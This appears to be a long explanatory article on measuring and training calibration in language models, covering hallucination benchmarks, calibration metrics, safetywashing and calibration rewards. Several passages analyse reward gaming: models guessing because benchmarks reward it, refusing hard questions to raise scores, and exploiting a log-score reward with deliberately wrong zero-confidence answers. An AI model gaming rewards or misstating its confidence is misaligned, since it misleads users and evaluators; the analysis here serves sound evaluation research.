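hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence is above 0.5. The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. Neither measure uses a stated confidence, so the results don't include a calibration error.

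The ten-answer example shows how differently the two scores behave when only the threshold for answering changes.

| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Confidence 0.6 or above | 5 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 60% |
| Confidence 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 14% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 removes two right answers and two wrong ones, so the net score stays at 20, while the hallucination rate falls from 60% to 14%. The rate is 0% for a model that never answers, and 100% for a model that answers everything and is never partly right, even if it makes only one mistake in a thousand questions.

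Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, first on version 1.1, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures, about 12%, is the share of wrong answers. The other 9% of replies were refusals or partly right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of replies that were not right, which is about 57%, though it could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded.

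Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. With 1.7 billion parameters, LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards and can't plausibly answer most of the questions correctly. It apparently gets its low rate by declining to answer very often. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on 8% of the other 95%, or 7.6% of all questions, and its net score would be about −3. Leaving aside partly right replies, 60% of the answers it gave would be wrong, compared with about 13% for Claude Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate would therefore mislead someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

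Hallucination rates are somewhat easier to compare over time than net scores. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Removing a question that a model gets right doesn't change its hallucination rate, because the formula doesn't count right answers.

When the benchmark appeared in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus was the best of 36 models, with an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8. These figures imply that 31% of its replies were wrong and its hallucination rate was about 49%. Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is no lower. If the two versions of the test are roughly comparable, most of the improvement came from higher accuracy, and little from declining a larger share of the questions the model would get wrong.

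Only three of the 36 models in 2025 had a net score above 0. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a program that declined every question would have come fourth. No model came close to declining every question. The most cautious model attempted 42% of them, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Because the benchmark penalizes wrong answers, GPT-5's net score was about ten points lower, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

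### Questions that have no answer

A model may decline a question about coal coke because it lacks a fact that somebody else could look up. When a question has a false premise or leaves out necessary information, declining is right however much the model knows. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers such questions. Its main finding, given in its subtitle, is that "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions".

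Unanswerable questions need different scoring. No answer to them could be right, so the correctness label applies to the decision to answer or decline. A program that always declined would get full marks on a test made only of such questions, so the test also needs answerable questions, as in UtilityBench, to detect excessive caution.

A confidence threshold may also fail here, because a model could have high confidence that its answer is the intended one and still fail to detect a false assumption in the question. Good results on AA-Omniscience therefore don't guarantee good results on unanswerable questions.

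### RiskEval and the price of a mistake

The benchmarks so far use one fixed instruction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduced RiskEval to test whether models become more cautious as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Under the scoring rule given in the prompt, a right answer earns 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The model must also state its confidence. The penalty λ ranges from 0.1 to 100, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. By the threshold rule, a model should answer at a confidence of 0.09 or more when the penalty is 0.1, but only at 0.99 or more when it is 100.

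The researchers tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They used all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the other sets at every penalty. One model extracted the decision, answer and confidence from each reply, and a separate call to a judge model graded the answer.

As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models' stated confidence barely changed and they still answered nearly every question. With a confidence of 0.9 and a penalty of 100, the expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, only 12% of the decisions made by DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode were consistent with its stated confidence.

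The researchers then added an instruction to use the confidence when deciding and to abstain if it was too low. The results were nearly the same. They conclude that the models strongly tend to answer, and that prompting doesn't easily change this. This seems likely, although both prompts also told the model to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer. They didn't test a prompt without those words, or one that gave the threshold.

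A simple program did better with the same information. It calculated a confidence threshold from the penalty and withheld every answer for which the model's stated confidence was below it. The table gives results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, which keeps large penalties from dominating the average. At a penalty of 100, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one subtracts 0.99.

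| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Score when the model decides | Score with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

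The threshold improved every model's score, but none of the ten reached 0, the score for always abstaining. The stated confidences were too inflated for the threshold to work properly. At a penalty of 10, it accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.91, and many wrong answers had confidences that high. The models' expected calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. With only 128 questions per penalty, chance would add a few percentage points to each error, which is small compared with these values.

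GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 because its confidence was lowest, so the threshold withheld nearly all its answers. It was neither the most accurate model nor the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even averaged over all penalties from 0.1 upwards, only Gemini 3 Flash had a positive score on this exam, at 0.005.

The threshold worked better where the models were better calibrated. On GPQA Diamond with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models had negative scores when they chose whether to answer, from −0.063 to −0.590. With the threshold, three models scored above 0, by at most 0.007, and a fourth scored 0, the same as never answering. The gains were small because few answers were certain enough to justify risking the penalty.

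On GSM8K, the threshold slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425. The model was underconfident on easy problems. Its average confidence was 0.81 although nearly all its answers were right, so the program withheld answers that were worth giving.

Calibration also varied greatly between question sets. Gemini 3 Flash had an ECE of 0.506 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.058 on GPQA Diamond and 0.020 on GSM8K. The prompts were the same, but the questions differed in difficulty and in how they were selected.

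RiskEval didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 4's hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience suggests that some newer models decline many questions when told to answer only if confident. But that benchmark uses the same instruction and penalty throughout, so it can't show whether those models would answer fewer questions as the penalty for mistakes rises.

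## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their expected calibration errors are 0 and 0.3, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The lower error could mean that the more accurate model estimates its uncertainty better, or only that its accuracy happens to match a fixed confidence of 0.9. A third model that is also right 60% of the time, but gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, has an error of 0 too.

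| | Strong | Weak, overconfident | Weak, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence in every answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strong model and the calibrated weak model are both perfectly calibrated, and neither can rank its answers, so the whole difference between their Brier scores comes from accuracy. A developer who turned the calibrated weak model into the strong one could report a much better Brier score without improving calibration.

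### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this effect in 26 open-weight chat models with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters. They used MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, and measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option. Across the models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy (after they reversed its sign so that higher was better), while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. For 27 base models, the figures were 98.6% and 2.5%. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance tests that measure much the same thing.

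Murphy's split of the Brier score explains the difference. If we combine his resolution and base-rate terms, two parts remain:

Brier score = E[ (P(Z = 1 | C) − C)² ] + E[ P(Z = 1 | C) × (1 − P(Z = 1 | C)) ]

The first part is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, is 0.09 for the strong model above and 0.24 for both weak ones. An RMS calibration error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, whereas raising accuracy from 60% to 90% at a constant, calibrated confidence lowers it by 0.15. When models' accuracies differ this much, differences in refinement far outweigh differences in calibration.

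Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models. They accept that the Brier score can isolate calibration when someone compares ways of adjusting a single model, because the model's accuracy then stays the same.

"Safetywashing" means presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. A lab that trains a larger model will usually get a better Brier score, and could advertise it as safety progress without having worked on calibration. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve.

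Greater accuracy doesn't always improve the Brier score. When the score uses only the confidence in the chosen answer, refinement is largest for a model that is right half the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which treats a lower Brier score as better calibration, gives a baseline of 0.1875 for a guesser that picks among four options at random and reports 0.25 confidence. A model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 is equally well calibrated and more accurate, but it gets a worse score of 0.25. Ren and colleagues averaged the squared differences over all the options. By that method the guesser still scores 0.1875, but the more accurate model scores 0.167 if it divides the rest of its probability evenly among the other options.

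*ConfidenceBench* applies the same baseline to refusals, scoring them as random guesses at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. This is sensible, but an honest answer with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.75 has an expected score above the 0.1875 given to a refusal. A model could therefore still improve its score by refusing those questions.

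### Three ways to control for accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend the criticism to ECE. If a model gives every answer the same confidence *q* and gets a fraction *a* of them right, its ECE is |*a* − *q*|. An overconfident model can therefore lower its ECE just by getting more answers right.

They compared eight pairs of open-weight models on five question sets, using stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. Three pairs were a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and the other five were one model with its reasoning on and off, or at high and low effort. Models with a larger lead in accuracy over their partner also tended to have a larger lead on ECE (the correlation between the gaps was −0.67, which is negative because lower ECE is better).

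Their method, ACE, compares the models again after controlling for accuracy in three ways. Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the total, so the models have equal accuracy on them. Distribution alignment keeps every answer but changes the weights. To lower a model's accuracy from a to b, it weights each right answer by b/a and each wrong answer by (1 − b)/(1 − a). Candidate alignment asks each model for its confidence in both models' answers, so that both judge the same answers.

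Their results for stated confidence on TriviaQA show how much the choice matters.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.7% | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 45.3% | 0.452 | 0.396 | 0.452 | 0.403 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 60.3% | 0.338 | 0.402 | 0.474 | 0.325 |

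Raw ECE ranks the larger model and the thinking mode as better calibrated. Distribution alignment reverses both rankings. Instance alignment also reverses them, but the margin is 0.006 each time, which is too small to be very meaningful. Candidate alignment doesn't change either ranking.

Alignment reversed 265 of the 720 rankings (37%), and 122 of those stayed reversed in at least 95% of resampled tests. The share reversed ranged from 0% to 53% for pairs that differed in size, depending on the signal, the measure and the kind of alignment, and reached 65% for pairs that differed in reasoning. Reversals were much more common when the two accuracies were more than ten percentage points apart. The raw ranking carries some information about the aligned one, since about half of the rankings would reverse if it carried none.

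### Matching can penalize a calibrated model

In the opening example, distribution alignment works as Yang and colleagues intend when the strong model is compared with the overconfident weak model. Matching the strong model to 60% accuracy raises its ECE from 0 to 0.30, the same as the overconfident model's, so two models with identical confidences get equal scores. But the calibrated weak model still has an ECE of 0, so it now looks better than the strong model, although both were perfectly calibrated before alignment.

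| ECE | Strong | Weak, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 0 |
| Both matched to 60% accuracy | 0.30 | 0 |
| Both matched to 90% accuracy | 0 | 0.30 |
| Only questions with the same outcome | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The last row assumes a test of 100 questions on which the strong model correctly answers every question that the weak model does. Both models are then right on 60 questions and wrong on 10. Their accuracy on those 70 questions is 86%, which is much closer to 0.9 than to 0.6.

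Which model scores better depends entirely on the direction of the matching. ACE puts the more accurate model at a disadvantage by matching it to the less accurate one. A perfectly calibrated model that always gave a confidence of 0.717 would get an ECE of 0.303 under the same reweighting as Qwen2.5 72B. The 72B model's ECE of 0.400 is therefore weak evidence that it is less well calibrated than the 7B model.

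This stems from a disagreement about what it means for two models to behave alike. In their theoretical argument, Yang and colleagues vary only accuracy, holding fixed the confidences that models give to right answers and to wrong answers. But two such models can't both be calibrated unless their confidences separate right from wrong answers perfectly. An answer given with 0.9 confidence is less likely to be right if it comes from the less accurate model, so that model should have given lower confidences. Its failure to do so seems to be the kind of error about its own reliability that a calibration measure should detect.

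Statisticians face a similar problem when they judge forecasts of extreme events. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and one who always forecast far too high. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the other's was 2.51. Over roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's was 1.35 and the other's was 1.16, so the bad forecaster appeared better. Lerch and colleagues advise against sorting cases by outcome, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping them by forecast, as ECE does. Instance and distribution alignment both select or weight answers by outcome, so a reversal under either doesn't prove that the raw ranking was wrong. Candidate alignment avoids this problem, but it measures how well a model judges a given answer, including another model's, which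 is a somewhat different skill.

### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies found that accuracy distorts comparisons of Brier scores. Their results differ on calibration error, which Ren and colleagues found to be nearly independent of accuracy. RMS calibration error and ECE are too similar for the choice between them to explain much of this difference.

The confidence signals probably explain more. Option probabilities can spread out when a model knows less, but stated confidences tend to stay high whatever the accuracy, as in the overconfident weak model. The full ACE results allow a rough check, with 15 comparisons between a smaller model and a larger, more accurate one. The larger model had the lower raw ECE in 13 comparisons with stated confidence, 10 with P(True) and 8 with agreement among samples. Accuracy therefore seems to distort ECE most for stated confidence, which Ren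 and colleagues didn't test. RMS errors on Humanity's Last Exam, which also uses stated confidence, have tended to fall as accuracy has risen.

The type of question matters too. On MMLU-Pro, ACE's closest counterpart to MMLU, the raw ECE winner remained the winner under all three alignments in 50% of cases, compared with only 21% to 25% on the other four sets.

The studies also chose models differently. Ren and colleagues ranked models from many developers, whose calibration could differ for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared closely related models, so there are fewer other explanations for differences in calibration. Their 40 data points reuse the same models and questions, which makes the correlation of −0.67 less certain than one from 40 independent points. A commenter on the LessWrong summary objected that such correlations describe the models someone happened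 to pick. adamk, one of the summary's writers, agreed that they depend on that choice and might not hold for more capable models.

The conflict is therefore smaller than it appears. The 20.1% figure is good evidence about option probabilities in chat models from 2024 and earlier, but it doesn't justify treating the RMS error of stated confidences as independent of accuracy, in those models or in current ones. Neither study tested the leading proprietary models.

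### When the total is what matters

Someone choosing a model may have no reason to exclude accuracy from the comparison. A doctor who consults a model benefits from both fewer wrong answers and well-calibrated confidence scores. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues for using proper scoring rules to measure what the user gets, and says calibration measures are useful mainly to developers deciding whether a system needs adjustment.

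The total should then include the error rate, as in the average-cost calculation. The error rate plus the Brier score is 0.19 for the strong model, 0.64 for the calibrated weak one and 0.73 for the overconfident one. This sum also ranks the model that is right half the time (0.75) ahead of the guesser (0.94), which the Brier score alone does not do.

Relying on calibration error also has a practical drawback, because giving every prediction the same confidence can bring the error close to 0. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on an image classifier with 85% accuracy on ImageNet, using its average accuracy on a separate sample as the confidence. Its accuracy didn't change and its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than three standard recalibration methods achieved, but its Brier score rose from 0.227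 to 0.275. They point out that several influential papers report only accuracy and calibration error, which can't reveal this trick.

These are good reasons to prefer a proper score when choosing a model, but they don't rebut the charge of safetywashing. A lower total loss can justify buying a model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at recognizing its own mistakes.

### Dividing by ability

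Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people's insight into their own performance. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes their usual solution, the ratio meta-d′/d′, which divides how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers by how well the person does the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the ratio for AI systems where possible, but notes that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is independent of ability.

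The ratio requires a task with two alternatives, so Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses another measure for open-ended questions. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes:

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

Here H is the entropy of the correctness labels and I is the reduction in that entropy from knowing the confidence. The measure is 0 for all three models in the opening table and 0.28 for the ten-answer example. It doesn't depend on whether the confidence values are accurate, so it can't replace a calibration measure.

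Cacioli applied it to four small models on TriviaQA. The least accurate, the base version of Llama 3 8B, scored 0.30 with 48% of its answers right, and the most accurate, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.15 with 63% right. Controlling for accuracy only helps if accuracy is measured correctly. In an earlier version of the paper, the automatic grader rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers but 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 13 points and moved it from first place to third.

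### What a fair comparison should report

The models should answer the same questions, with the same prompts, confidence signal and rule for refusals. People should check the grader on a sample of each model's answers. For each model, the report should include the Brier score and its two parts, along with the details that belong with any ECE. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) suggests adding the logarithmic score. Confidence intervals for the differences between models should be computed by resampling the questions and using the same resample for both models, as Yang and colleagues did, because the same questions are often hard for both.

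Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default and instance alignment as a check. It would be safer to match accuracies in both directions and treat the ranking as unsettled if the two results conflict, as they do for the two calibrated models above.

Varying the difficulty of the questions tests more directly whether a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. Sorting the questions before any model answers them, for example by how many people get them right, keeps the models' own results from affecting the selection. Suppose the strong model is right on 90% of the easier questions and 60% of the harder ones. If it gives 0.9 confidence on both sets, its ECE is 0.30 on the harder set, and its ECE of 0 on the easier set was a coincidence. If its confidence drops to about 0.6 on the harder set, it reflects the model's lower accuracy there.

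## How training changes calibration

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly through instruction tuning on examples of good replies and partly through reinforcement learning, which makes the model's highly rewarded replies more likely. Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, although nobody designed it to, and post-training often makes the calibration worse.

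### Why predicting text produces calibrated probabilities

For each token, the pretraining loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model gets its lowest average loss by giving every possible token its true probability. Suppose one kind of sentence continues with one word 60% of the time and with another 40% of the time. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673, compared with 0.984 for a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

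A proper score makes the true probabilities the best ones to report, but a model could still fail to learn them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains why training should get close. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% on all of them would cut the loss by 0.023 per question. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower the loss. It then assumes that pretraining finds any correction that is easy to learn, which is plausible but has only partial theoretical support.

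In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar argument for a weaker property. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare how often those texts occur in the training data and in the model's output. If the two frequencies differ, multiplying the probabilities of all those texts by the same factor would lower the loss. This checks calibration at only one cutoff, whereas expected calibration error covers the whole range of confidences.

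Calibration is harder to achieve for whole answers than for single tokens. To become less likely to answer "Paris" in any phrasing, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs some indication of what its answer will be before it writes anything. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first, because the answer to a hard problem may become clear only at the end of the reasoning.

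The researchers tested this in over 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses per question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, for example, their most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples gave it.

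Durai (2025) reports in *Phases of Uncertainty* that in repeated training runs of GPT-2, a small early model, confidence kept rising late in training while calibration got worse, especially on data unlike the training text. The theory predicts good calibration only on text similar to the training data, so this result doesn't refute it, but it suggests that the last version of a model isn't always the best calibrated.

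A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. A base model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are calibrated, but if the model has to write a date, it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of this point in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is an estimate of how much the model has never seen.

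"Calibrated" in that title means that the model's probabilities match the training text, so the title doesn't imply that calibrating a model's confidence in its answers causes errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid all errors by answering from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know". A confidence of 1 in each of its answers would then be perfectly calibrated.

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

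The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. It plots the probability GPT-4 gave each option on a set of multiple-choice questions against how often that option was right. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, where probability equals accuracy, and the post-trained model's points are much further away.

Post-training damaged some uncertainty signals more than others. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that post-trained GPT-4's stated confidences were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a standard adjustment. The model apparently still had some information about uncertainty that its raw token probabilities no longer reflected well.

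The benchmark by Müller and colleagues shows that the problem extends well beyond GPT-4. Most instruction-tuned models, with Mistral's as the main exception, put nearly all their probability on one option letter. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, after settling on one option early in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned at length about several options, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better.

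Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this pattern, but they can't test this because the developers haven't disclosed their training methods. The exceptions are also limited. Mistral's instruction-tuned models avoided the collapse, but its reasoning model didn't, and in Althoubi's experiments, described earlier, a version of Qwen3 had a higher answer probability when it was wrong.

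Müller and colleagues argue that this collapse is worse than ordinary overconfidence because no later adjustment can restore the lost information. However, a calibration plot can't show whether the information is gone, since 0.999 and 0.99999 fall in the same bin. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found both problems after training Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for right answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the probabilities of the model's answer tokens were far too high (an ECE of 0.36) but still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.72). On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

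*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* helps to identify which part of post-training worsens calibration. It measured three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (training on pairs of replies to favour the better one), was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike preference training, fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining.

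*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data. Fine-tuning on examples restored good calibration. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. The data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so fine-tuning without such questions might help less.

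### Rewards for right answers

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a group, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. The model gives answer A with some probability and answer B otherwise.

| Probability of choosing A | Average pretraining loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
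|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.560 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.600 |

If answer A is correct 60% of the time, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. The reward, however, keeps rising until the model always chooses A. This is sensible for a system that has to give one answer, but the probability of A is now 1 and no longer reflects the 40% chance that A is wrong.

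This reward does not directly affect the confidence a model states, because it is the same whatever number the model gives. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the trained model answered 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores, because both measures would equal its error rate.

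The base model had an even worse ECE on HotpotQA, 0.53, because it answered only 39.7% of the questions correctly, so training appeared to improve calibration. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after training. Damani and colleagues state generally that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. This fits the results on those six sets, but not the ECE on the kind of questions used in training.

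### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that public benchmarks encourage the same behaviour. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. This can't be less than 0, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. The first declines those 40 questions and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of them right on average, and scores about 64. It ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, although about 36 of its answers are wrong.

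Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a false statement. They conclude that more hallucination tests won't be enough while most influential tests reward guessing.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This reverses the earlier threshold rule by deriving the penalty from the threshold. A target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2 by mistake). With a target of 0.5, the penalty is 1, and the cautious model above still scores 60 while the guesser falls to 28.

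Some school and university entrance exams have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add such penalties to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. They also want each question to state a confidence target, the level above which a model should answer. A single model could then do best at every target by answering only when its confidence is high enough, whereas without a stated target the best model could differ between users. They call this way of answering *behavioural calibration*, and testers can check it without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

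One objection is that a model may not adjust its answers to the target. In the RiskEval tests described earlier, models told the penalty kept answering when their own confidence was too low to justify it. But the proposal is mainly meant to change what developers train for, and RiskEval tested models trained under the old incentives.

A more serious gap is the lack of direct evidence that benchmark grading causes models to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading, but they don't show that a change in grading would change the models. Hallucination rates also vary widely between developers whose models are tested on the same public benchmarks. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 has a far lower rate than Claude Fable 5.2, so developers' choices matter too.

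Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is, so a biography with one false date counts the same as one with twenty. It also leaves out useful responses such as hedging or asking what the user meant. They add that the ideal penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does, but that harm varies from user to user, so any fixed target is somewhat arbitrary.

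### The Brier score as a reward

Instead of rewarding only right answers, a developer can also reward accurate confidences. Damani and colleagues do this with a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence q. With Z as the correctness label, the reward is

reward = Z − (q − Z)²

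A right answer receives 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one receives −q². The average over many answers is accuracy minus the Brier score. This equals 1 minus the sum of error rate and Brier score, the same sum obtained by averaging the loss over all users. For the ten-answer example, the average would be 0.5 − 0.196 = 0.304.

A model might seem able to exploit this reward by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and giving it a confidence of 0, which makes the Brier term perfect. The arithmetic rules this out. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best report is q = p, and the expected Brier term is then p(1 − p). The expected reward is

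p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. The logarithmic score, although proper, doesn't have this effect. With an honest report, it gives an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Probability of being right | Reward with the Brier term | Reward with the logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|
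| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic term, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0, which is more than an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right would score on average. The model would try to answer correctly only when its chance of success was above about 65%. Giving more weight to correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

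The Brier term is safe only if correctness has enough weight. If a right answer earned 0.5 instead of 1, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.06, so a deliberately wrong answer would again be better. Even at full weight, the incentive to attempt hard questions is fairly weak. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 when the reward is for correctness alone.

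Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They ran a second experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with training on the correctness reward alone, and with a separate classifier that estimates the confidence of the correctness-trained model. "Other questions" come from datasets outside the training domain.

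| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
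| Mathematics: correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

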